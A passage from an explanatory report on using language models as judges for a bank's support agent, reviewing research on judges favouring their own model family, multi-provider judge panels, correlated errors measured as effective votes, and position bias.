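On the overall task, each judge gave its own model a higher score than the other judge did. The differences were only about five networks for GPT-5.4 and four for Gemini, and both judges ranked the four agents in the same order. But Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 was 12 points with GPT-5.4 as judge and 23 with Gemini as judge, so the choice of judge matters when measuring the margin between them.

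The component scores don't show the same pattern. Gemini gave GPT-5.4's descriptions higher marks than GPT-5.4 did, and it scored Claude's slightly above its own. Khan and colleagues conclude that neither judge consistently favours its own family. As a precaution, they report the lower of the two judges' marks for each item. On a sample of ten networks, these lower marks agreed well with human ones (a kappa of 0.76 for components and 0.80 for the overall task).

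*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tests more formally whether judges favour models from their own family, using health advice in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Three models, from the Llama, Qwen and Sarvam families, answered the same questions. The team measured how far each judge scored one model's answer above or below the average of the three, then subtracted the same difference in the human scores to remove real differences in quality. They also subtracted the average result for judges outside that model's family, which removes any preference that all judges share and leaves the family preference.

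The difference was 0.028 standard deviations for Sarvam, −0.035 for Qwen and −0.008 for Llama. To test whether chance could explain these values, the team randomly reassigned judges to families 20,000 times. For every family, more than half of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large, so the test showed no effect.

Two things limit this result. The reported probabilities imply that the test could easily have missed a preference of a tenth of a standard deviation. The judges were also poor graders of this material. Their scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human scores, so a bank wouldn't want to use such a judge even if it treated every family equally.

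### Reference answers and open-ended grading

The judges in the first two of these studies had a correct answer to compare with, which leaves less room for subjective judgment and can supply facts the judge lacks. Having that answer probably explains much of the stability. If so, the results may not carry over to a judge that has to rate replies without one.

Mukherjee and colleagues provide a useful comparison from a second benchmark, on everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Five judges and three human raters scored the same answers on three criteria. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters:

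| Criterion | Judge and human | Human and human | Judge agreement as a share of human agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (verifiable requirements) | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |

The judges came close to human agreement only where they could check the answer against stated requirements. They fell short on hallucination even though it was a yes-or-no question, so a pass-or-fail format alone doesn't guarantee a good match.

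In Pombal and colleagues' study, coding tests produced some of the strongest favouritism even though they had objectively correct results, while simple instructions such as "no commas" produced very little. The difference may be that a judge can see a comma but can't see hidden tests, so it has to work out whether the code would pass them. If so, an objectively correct answer that the judge never sees protects less against favouritism than a criterion it can check using the material in its prompt.

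Evidence on fully open-ended work is thinner. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) used three judges to pick the more constructive of two pieces of writing feedback, with no reference answer. The judges, all from 2024, were larger relatives of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models that wrote most of the feedback. The paper describes the judges' model-family preferences as minor. Agreement among the judges was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

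Five people with writing or editing experience also rated some of the feedback. They preferred the trained Gemma model to the untrained one and put Gemini 2.5 Flash last, the same order as the judges, so family preference alone is unlikely to explain it. But the human raters agreed with one another even less than the judges did, with an alpha of 0.31 for ratings on a five-point scale.

This makes Husain's method harder to apply, because it needs labels that people can agree on. If two of the bank's analysts often disagree about whether a reply is empathetic, the judge's TPR and TNR will depend on whose labels the bank uses. The bank could ask narrower questions, such as whether the reply acknowledges the customer's complaint. These are easier to label, but the bank then has to decide whether they still cover what it meant by empathy.

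A team also can't always get a judge to agree with human raters by adjusting its prompt or training. On the health questions, Mukherjee and colleagues tried adding human-rated examples to the prompt, fine-tuning the judges on human scores, and several combinations. The best result was a correlation of 0.184 with human scores, compared with 0.123 for GPT-5.5 without such help. Fine-tuning made the judges use a wider range of scores and changed how they scored individual answers, but at most 3.5% of that change moved them towards the human scores. These judges scored broad qualities such as helpfulness and completeness, so the experiment doesn't contradict Husain's claim about narrow questions, but it suggests that the claim stops holding somewhere between narrow questions and broad qualities like these.

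Small models trained on human labels can also replace the general-purpose judge. Stahl and colleagues trained small scoring models on 1,920 human-rated pieces of feedback. On overall constructiveness, the models' scores correlated at 0.43 with new human ratings, compared with 0.38 for the three language-model judges together. The difference is modest, but a team that already has enough labels may not need to choose a provider for its judge.

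### What one model saves

For the bank, the most obvious benefit of using one provider is less work on contracts and security reviews. Support conversations contain names, addresses and card problems, and a single provider would handle them under one set of terms for storage and deletion. If the judge came from a second company, that company would receive the same conversations, so the bank's lawyers and security staff would have to approve it too. The bank could avoid some of this work if a host it already uses offers both companies' models.

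Using the same model also reduces maintenance. The bank's engineers manage one account and follow one set of usage limits and one schedule of model retirements. They can spend the time they save on labelling, which does more to reveal a bad judge than adding a second provider would. However, an outage at the provider stops both the agent and the judge.

If the bank upgrades both the agent and the judge to a new model on the same day and the pass rate rises from 80% to 84%, it can't tell whether the answers improved or the judge became more lenient. To avoid this, it can keep the old model as judge while it tests the new agent, and label a sample of the new agent's answers before trusting the judge's marks.

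## The case for a panel of judges from several providers

A team can also have judges from several companies grade every answer. The judges should differ in which models they favour and which errors they miss, so the majority can often outvote a judge that grades an answer wrongly. For the bank's 1,000 answers, a panel of one GPT, one Claude and one Gemini model would need 3,000 judge calls, compared with 1,000 for a single judge.

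### Three small judges against one large one

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed the design that most later research on panels starts from. At the time, many teams used GPT-4 as their only judge, although it was expensive and seemed to favour its own answers. Verga and colleagues, who worked at Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models from different families: Cohere's own Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All of these models are now obsolete.

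Each judge graded the answers without seeing the other judges' marks. On factual questions, the judges had a reference answer and marked each response correct or incorrect, and the majority decided. The table shows how well the marks agreed with those of human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa:

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
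| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every dataset. It only narrowly beat its best member on the first two, and on HotpotQA Claude 3 Haiku alone did better than the panel. Much of GPT-4's deficit on Natural Questions came from the prompt. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 was drawing on outside knowledge instead of comparing the answer with the reference. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa rose to 0.725, which closed about 70% of the gap to the panel.

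The panel had a clearer advantage in ranking models. The team averaged the judges' scores on 500 difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between answers from two anonymous models, and compared the resulting ranking with the public's. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.778 for the panel, 0.667 for GPT-4 and 0.730 for the best small judge.

Verga and colleagues also looked for favouritism. On two sets of multi-step questions, they compared the accuracy each judge reported for each agent with the accuracy based on human judgments. The panel's deviations from the human-judged accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On one of these sets, each model that served as both agent and judge got its most inflated score from itself.

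The panel cost seven to eight times less to run than GPT-4 Turbo because it used small models. A panel of three flagship models would cost roughly three times as much as one of them.

### How a panel dilutes favouritism

Suppose three judges score agents out of 100, and one judge gives an agent from its own provider 6 points too many. This raises the average of the three scores by 6 / 3 = 2 points, whereas using that judge alone would raise the agent's score by the full 6. If two of the three judges came from the agent's provider and each added 6 points, the average would rise by 4.

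A majority vote can reduce the effect further, because one judge's mark matters only when the other two disagree. Suppose each of three judges wrongly passes 10% of an unrelated agent's bad answers, but the one judge related to the agent passes 30%. If the judges err independently, the two unrelated judges disagree on 18% of the bad answers. The related judge's extra leniency of 20 percentage points then lets through only an additional 3.6% of the bad answers (20% of 18%).

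If the bank knows the agent's family and can find a good judge outside it, that judge alone should add no family preference, whereas a panel that includes a judge from the agent's family still adds 2 points. A panel makes more sense for ranking models from many companies, because there may be no judge unrelated to all of them. If three agents each have one judge from their own family on the panel, and every judge favors its own family equally, all three gain 2 points and their order stays the same. An agent from a fourth company, with no such judge on the panel, would score 2 points too low relative to the other three.

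### The jury theorem

The argument that a panel should also make fewer mistakes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns voters choosing between a right and a wrong option. If each voter is right more than half the time and they err independently, then the majority's accuracy rises with the number of voters and approaches 100%. For three voters who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability:

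p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p = 0.8, this gives 89.6%. Nine such voters would reach 98%.

How much a panel improves on a single judge depends on how independent the judges' errors are. If nine judges are each right 80% of the time and always fail on the same answers, the panel is also right 80% of the time.

The theorem also implies that adding judges makes a panel less accurate when each judge is more likely to be wrong than right. If each judge is right only 30% of the time on questions about working days, a majority of three independent judges is right 22% of the time and a majority of nine about 10%. The larger panel answers these questions more consistently, but more of its answers are wrong.

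### Nine judges worth about two

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how far a real panel falls short of independence. The panel's nine judges, released in 2024 and 2025, came from seven model families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 4 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

In the main tests, the judges classified short texts rather than grading other models' answers, so they could be compared with a large number of people. For two datasets, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For a third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explains what happened. Kohli used 1,000 items from each dataset. A hundred people had labelled every item, and their most common label counted as correct.

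Kohli marked each judge's wrong answers 1 and its right answers 0, then calculated the correlation between these marks for each pair of judges. On MNLI, the correlation averaged 0.391 over all 36 pairs.

A formula from survey statistics converts this average into an effective number of votes. The mean of n independent votes, each with variance σ², has a variance of σ² / n. If k votes have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is σ² × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k. The effective number of votes is the n that makes the two variances equal:

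n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.391, Kohli's panel of nine judges is equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges at the same correlation would bring this number closer to its limit of 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli also simulated the accuracy the panel would have had if its members had kept their individual error rates on easy, medium and hard items but erred independently. The last row of the table covers RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers, so it is the closest of the four tests to ordinary grading:

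| Dataset | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by two items in 1,000. On SNLI, the other eight judges outvoted Claude Sonnet 4.5 often enough that the panel scored 6.5 percentage points below it.

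Agreement between the judges was also weaker evidence than it would have been if they had erred independently. All nine gave the same label on 319 MNLI items, and that label was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). With independent errors, only about 0.02% of unanimous labels would have been wrong.

This is partly because the items are hard. At least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Even on those easier items, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. Rewording the prompt barely changed the result for the full set, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

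People's errors overlapped less than the models' did. Kohli estimated that human panels were worth 5.79 votes on MNLI, 4.78 on SNLI and 4.03 on AlphaNLI. However, Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels per item at random from the overall human distribution, which treats annotators as interchangeable. Analysts who trained together may share more mistakes than strangers would.

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered little of the lost accuracy. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate judges, and also tried a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene that estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one on any dataset. On MNLI, Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a simple majority (70.7%). A third method, which accounts for correlations between judges, raised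 accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%. If most judges make the same mistake, the votes look much as they would if those judges were right, so they contain little evidence that any method could use to detect the mistake.

Adding judges doesn't help much either. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the test on the same three tasks with 32 judges. The panel was worth only 1.97 to 2.23 votes.

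Li and colleagues also measured how accurately the panel estimated the split in human opinion, which is more relevant to questions without a single right answer, such as whether a reply is polite. If 60 of 100 people call a reply polite, an ideal panel would also split 60 to 40. They calculated how many randomly chosen people would estimate the split as accurately as the panel did. The 32 judges were as accurate as 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI.

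### What mixing families adds

If judges from different companies share so many errors, a panel from a single company might do nearly as well. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) has figures that seem to answer whether it would. The team, at Amazon, used a panel to check the labels of 12,726 artificial product listings. For each listing, a judge decided whether the text supported, contradicted or left open a claim about the product, such as that a laptop stand is silver. Seven models from seven companies judged every listing under three prompts, giving 21 judge configurations.

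The average error correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. For a panel of three, this works out as:

- one family: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.53) = 1.46 effective votes
- three families: 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 1.79 effective votes

Mixing families would therefore add a third of a vote. But the study had only one model from each family, so every "within-family" pair is the same model with two different prompts. The figure of 0.53 shows how little a second prompt adds, and the study didn't test what a second Claude or GPT model would add.

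Kohli's panel included two pairs of models from the same family. The correlation was 0.437 between the OpenAI models and 0.435 between the Llama models, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different families. At these correlations, three judges from one family would be worth 1.60 independent votes, and three from different families would be worth 1.69. The gap between same-family and different-family correlations was larger on RewardBench (0.109 instead of 0.047), but two same-family pairs are too few to establish a general rule. On MNLI, the highest correlation (0.603) was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

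The accuracy figures from *SynthAVE* also support mixed panels. A single configuration was right 88.0% of the time on average. One model with three prompts reached 89.9%, and three models from different families with one prompt reached 91.8%. So about half of the improvement came from asking more than once, and the rest from using different models.

All 21 configurations together reached 95.2%, about three points more than the best single one (92.1%). However, the way Scarinci and colleagues built their reference labels gives the panel an advantage. The process that created the listings also gave each one a label, and the team accepted that label without human review if the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9% of the listings. On those, the panel is correct by definition, while a single judge that disagrees counts as wrong even when it is right. The result therefore may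 not contradict Kohli's finding that panels rarely beat their best member.

An expert decided the remaining 1,416 cases and agreed with the panel in 786 of them, or 56%. The team also had an expert check 400 of the accepted labels, and 12 were wrong. They therefore estimate that about 2% of all the final labels are wrong. The panel had agreed with those wrong labels, so they could account for most of its three-point lead.

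### Why the gains flatten near three judges

The formula for effective votes implies that the first few judges provide most of the benefit. With an average correlation of 0.5, the numbers are:

| Judges | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 2.00 |

Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, found the same pattern with judges that give scores instead of votes. They used 13 open models, with 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, to rate answers for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. The error relative to the reference scores fell sharply when the panel grew from one judge to three, but a fourth judge made little further difference.

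One paper estimates that three judges were worth about 1.5 votes, based on how often pairs of judges both came close to the reference score. It also reports average correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between the judges' raw scores. These aren't comparable with Kohli's error correlations, because two judges that are both right will also give similar scores.

Using more than three judges can improve accuracy. This comparison stopped at four, but in *SynthAVE*, with one prompt per model, accuracy rose from 91.8% with three model families to 93.2% with seven. A larger panel could help more if the judges made more varied mistakes.

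In a panel of three, one failing judge can also distort the average. Judges sometimes return text that the scoring software can't read, and the software may record a zero. The smallest judge in Acharya and colleagues' study failed this way on a third of the items in one benchmark. If two judges give an answer 4 out of 5 and the third judge's unreadable output is recorded as a zero, the average is 2.7.

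Acharya and colleagues recommend replacing the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' scores. When three judges each give a single score, this is the middle score, so the example would get a 4. In one test, the team corrupted 30% of the scores by randomly setting each quality to its highest or lowest value. For a panel of three small models, the geometric median then had about 19% less error than the average. On uncorrupted scores, its error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's.

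Using the middle score also reduces the effect of a judge favouring a related model. If two judges give an agent 80 and a third judge related to the agent's model gives it 86, the average is 82, but the middle score is 80. This protection fails when two of the three judges share the same bias.

### Choosing without labels

Kohli's strongest evidence against panels is that the best single judge usually does better than a panel. But Kohli acknowledges that a team can't identify that judge without correct labels. The best judge also changes from task to task. Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on MNLI, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on SNLI and RewardBench. In the tests by Verga and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku agreed best with people on two of the question sets and Command R on the third.

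A panel is the better choice for a team without labels, which would otherwise have to pick a single judge more or less blindly. On MNLI, the nine judges' accuracy ranged from 64.4% to 71.8% and averaged 67.5%. The panel reached 72.0%, 4.5 points more than a randomly chosen judge would achieve on average.

A few labels may not be enough for the bank to pick a single judge with confidence. With 100 labelled answers, the margin of error for a judge that is 84% accurate is about 7 points, slightly more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over the panel on SNLI. With 1,000 labels, the margin falls to just over 2 points, and the bank could be more confident in its choice.

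Labels can also help a team choose the panel's members. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and tried replacing up to two of them. On every dataset, they found a panel with more varied errors that was also 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked among the top six, and the replacements ranked 15th or lower. A strong judge that repeats another's mistakes can add less than a weaker judge that makes different ones. But the accuracy gains are small, and the search covered about 3,600 combinations for a panel of five, so some of the improvement may be luck.

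A panel can dilute favouritism even when its judges share errors. A three-judge panel worth only two independent votes can still reduce one judge's 6-point favour to 2 points. But it can't fix the bank's working-days problem if all three judges count calendar days, because they will all pass the 60 wrong answers.

Disagreement within a panel can help a team decide which answers people should check. When Kohli's nine judges disagreed on an MNLI item, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Checking all 681 of those items by hand would have exposed about 251 of the panel's 280 errors. The judges were unanimous on the other 29, so the team would also need to check a sample of the items on which all the judges agreed.

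## How much of the measured favouritism is real

How much the bank would gain from a second provider depends partly on how strongly judges favour their own answers and those of related models. Published figures can exaggerate this favouritism, because a judge may also pick its own answer when that answer is better, or when it can't tell which answer is right and guesses. A judge that guesses picks its own answer about half the time.

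Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's on 100 questions. Its own answer is better on 60 of them, and it picks correctly every time. On the other 40, the other model's answer is better, but the judge lacks the knowledge needed either to answer well or to tell which answer is better, so it effectively picks at random. It then chooses its own answer about 80 times, 20 more than it should, even though authorship played no part in its choices.

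### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, dealt with the first explanation by using tasks with checkable answers: maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and programming problems (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, all from 2024, compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The main measures use only questions on which exactly one of the two answers is right:

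- The legitimate self-preference ratio takes all the judge's votes for itself and gives the share in which its own answer was right.
- The harmful self-preference propensity takes the questions that the judge got wrong and the rival got right, and gives the share on which the judge still voted for itself.

On MATH500, 97% of Qwen2.5 72B's votes for itself were legitimate, but its harmful propensity, the rate at which it votes for itself when it is wrong, was 86%. Both figures can be high because a strong model is seldom wrong. If a model answers 960 of 1,000 questions correctly, it might vote for itself on all of those and on 34 of the other 40. Then 97% of its votes for itself would be legitimate, but it would have voted for 85% of its wrong answers.

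Models that did better on a task were generally more accurate judges of it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. But stronger models tended to have a higher harmful propensity, especially on MATH500 and MMLU.

The harmful propensity still doesn't isolate favouritism, because it is measured only on questions the judge itself got wrong. On those questions, the judge may prefer the same wrong answer whichever model gave it.

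### Gold judgments

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* uses other models as a stand-in. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 vote on each pair of answers, and the majority counts as the gold judgment. The bias score is then:

bias = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the gold judges pick it

In one comparison, Qwen2.5 72B as judge preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama as judge preferred Qwen's 50.0% of the time. The gold judges preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though the difference between its verdicts and Llama's looks like mild favouritism.

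The gold judgments matched human judgments on 74 of 100 pairs. The stronger model's win rate was 66% by one set of judgments and 63% by the other, so a bias score of two or three points may not mean much.

Larger models had lower bias scores. Against the same Llama model, Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5 14B scored 2.1. However, random guessing could produce the smaller model's score. A judge that picks at random chooses its own answer in 50% of pairs, so if its answer is better in only 8% of them, its bias score is 42.

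### Replacing one wrong answer with another

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a test to separate guessing from favouritism. They start with a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference model's answer. They then find other models whose answers to the same question were also worse than the reference. The judge compares its own answer with the reference, and then compares each substitute with the reference. The difference for one question x is:

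d(x) = s(own answer, reference) − s(substitute, reference)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer named, averaged over both orders of presentation. If there are several substitutes, the test averages over them. If the judge is only guessing, or shares the substitute's mistake, d will be close to zero. The test statistic for N questions is that of a paired t-test:

t = mean of d / √(variance of d / N)

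The null hypothesis is that the judge doesn't favour its own inferior answers over other models' inferior answers. Only a clearly positive t counts against it.

The team reran the experiments of four earlier papers, including Chen and colleagues, *Beyond the Surface* and Panickssery and colleagues, with 16 models and nine datasets. A selection of results shows how much the judges differed (the column for substitutes subtracts the published difference from the published rate):

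| Judge | Dataset | Votes for own inferior answer | Votes for substitutes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
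| GPT-4 | XSUM (news summaries) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B, which had the very high bias score, was guessing: it chose inferior answers half the time, whichever model had written them. In 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset, the judge still favoured its own answers by a statistically significant margin. In another 21, the margin was zero or negative.

Roytburg and colleagues report in their introduction that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference. Their abstract applies the figure to a different quantity, but the results support the introduction. Without the four experiments on news summaries, the difference is on average 89.55% smaller than the judge's original rate of voting for its own inferior answers. Some reductions exceed 100% because the difference was negative. Counting those as 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

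Individual judges differ from this average. Gemma 2 9B kept more than half of its measured self-preference on AlpacaEval, and the two large models in the table kept about a third of theirs on MMLU. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the difference on MMLU rose with model size, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3 for the 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B models.

The test depends on the substitutes being about as bad as the judge's own answers. The results were similar but less precise when the substitutes were limited to those with the same wrong answer as the judge, or to those from the two models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own model family changed the results little.

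The match is weakest for the news summaries. GPT-4's substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's but still worse than the reference, which could explain why GPT-4 seemed to disfavour its own work. Strong judges also make few mistakes to test, so the 20.0-point difference for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 comes from only 20 wrong answers.

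Chen and colleagues had found that harmful self-preference falls when the judge reasons before voting. But the benefit is inconsistent when substitutes are used as a baseline. Reasoning reduced Llama 3.3 70B's difference on MMLU from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but raised Qwen2.5 14B's difference on MATH500 from −2.8 to 18.4.

A judge that guesses is still a problem for the bank because it passes bad replies, but changing provider helps only if the new judge is more accurate.

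### Comparing judges on the same answers

Roytburg and colleagues kept the same judge and changed the answer. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did the reverse, using four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). No judge graded its own output, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

One judge from each of four model families compared the families' answers in pairs on 194 open-ended prompts. Each judge saw all six pairs in both orders, which gives 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. An answer scored 1 if it won in both orders and 0.5 if it won in only one.

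The average scores form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each family being judged. Favouritism can be measured along a row or down a column. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 and the other three families' answers 0.460, a difference of 0.160 along the row. But the other three judges also scored Qwen's answers highly, with an average of 0.544, so the difference down the column between the Qwen judge and the others is only 0.076.

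| Family | Score from its own judge | Score its judge gave the other families | Score it got from the other judges | Row difference | Column difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

Yi shows the opposite problem. The Yi judge seems neutral when its scores for Yi's answers are compared with its scores for other models' answers, but only because Yi's answers were weak. The other judges scored Yi's answers much lower than the Yi judge did.

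A little algebra shows why the two comparisons differ. The score that judge j gives family c has three parts:

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + g_jc

The term b_c measures how much better or worse than average the family's answers do across all judges, and g_jc is the extra support they get from this judge. Each comparison splits one point, so every judge's scores average 0.5, and the formula needs no term for generous or severe judges. The b terms sum to zero across families, and the g terms sum to zero in every row and column.

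For a family f, the score from its own judge is 0.5 + b_f + g_ff. The row has to average 0.5, so the other three scores in it average 0.5 − (b_f + g_ff) / 3. Subtracting gives:

row difference = 4/3 × (b_f + g_ff)

Down the column, every score contains the same b_f, which cancels out. The other three g terms average −g_ff / 3, so:

column difference = 4/3 × g_ff

Unlike the column difference, the row difference therefore mixes favouritism with quality. The row differences correlated at 0.95 with the families' overall strength, while the column differences correlated at −0.24.

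Averaged over the four families, a judge scored its relatives' answers 6.7 percentage points higher than the other judges did (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). The difference was statistically significant for every family.

Two people with graduate training in language technology compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, and they agreed on 266. If related judges were only recognising better answers, adding these human verdicts to the statistical model should have reduced the family effect, but across the 248 pairs that could be matched, the coefficient for sharing a family rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. The human verdicts were noisy, though, with a kappa of 0.482 between the two people.

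The column difference assumes that all the judges are equally good at telling strong answers from weak ones, and these checks don't address that assumption. A judge that guesses gives every family 0.5. The other judges gave Yi 0.421, so a Yi judge that guessed would produce a column difference of 0.079, nearly the same as the measured 0.076. A judge from the strongest family could also give its own family a higher score simply because it recognises good answers more reliably than the other judges do. Chen and colleagues found that better models are usually better judges, so both patterns are plausible here.

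Guessing can't explain all of the measured favouritism. Gemma's answers were weaker than average, yet the Gemma judge scored them at 0.543. Guessing would have raised their score to 0.5 at most, which leaves about half of Gemma's column difference unexplained.

### Familiar text and the 61% figure

Awuni and colleagues also tested the idea, proposed by Wataoka and colleagues, that judges favour text that is more predictable to them. They measured the average log-probability that the judge assigned to the tokens (words or parts of words) in the first 400 characters of each answer. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, so judges assigned about twice the probability to each token, on average, when the answer came from their own family.

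When they added this measure to their statistical model, the coefficient for sharing a family fell from 0.299 to 0.116, a drop of 61%. It's tempting to conclude that familiarity causes 61% of family preference, but Awuni and colleagues give several reasons not to:

- In this kind of non-linear model, coefficients can change when a variable is added, even if that variable isn't part of the cause.
- Some third feature of the text could make it both more predictable and more highly rated.
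- Predictable text may also be clearer, in which case the judge is partly rewarding quality.

A causal test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same. For now, a team can treat a large gap in log-probability as a warning sign if its judge exposes log-probabilities, which many closed models don't.

### Position bias

Many judges also favour answers in a particular position, either first or second, which researchers call position bias. This can look like self-preference if a test always puts the judge's own answer in the favoured position. Testing each pair in both orders removes this problem and shows how often the order changes the judge's choice.

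The judges in Awuni and colleagues' study reversed themselves on 55.4% of pairs. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. Ordinary inconsistency can't explain rates above 50%. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, independently of the order, the two verdicts differ with probability:

2p(1 − p)

This is at most 50%, when p is 0.5. By contrast, a judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses itself with probability:

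q² + (1 − q)²

A q of about 0.88 produces Gemma's rate. If Gemma judged each pair only once, its verdicts would depend mostly on which answer came first.

The preferred position varies between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave inconsistent verdicts on 908 pairs of summaries when their order was swapped. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was inconsistent on 142 pairs and favoured the second position only slightly.

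Newer and larger models usually show less position bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. A judge with a small gap can still change its verdicts when the answers are swapped, because changes that favour the first position can cancel out changes that favour the second. Consistency also depends on the material being judged. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 78.7% of pairs in one of the writing datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026).

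The order effects that Xu and colleagues found in rubrics can also change which answer wins. Even with gpt-oss-120B, their least biased judge, replacing a fixed order with a balanced one changed the top-ranked answer on 21% to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset.

If the bank compares two versions of its agent on 1,000 questions, judging each pair of answers in both orders takes 2,000 calls. Counting verdicts that reverse with the order as ties cancels the position bias, but it also hides any real preference on those pairs. When Awuni and colleagues kept only pairs with consistent verdicts, family preference rose from 6.7 to 21.1 points. They don't treat the higher figure as a corrected estimate, because dropping the reversed pairs changes the mix of judges and questions. The Qwen judge contributes many more of the remaining pairs than the Gemma judge.

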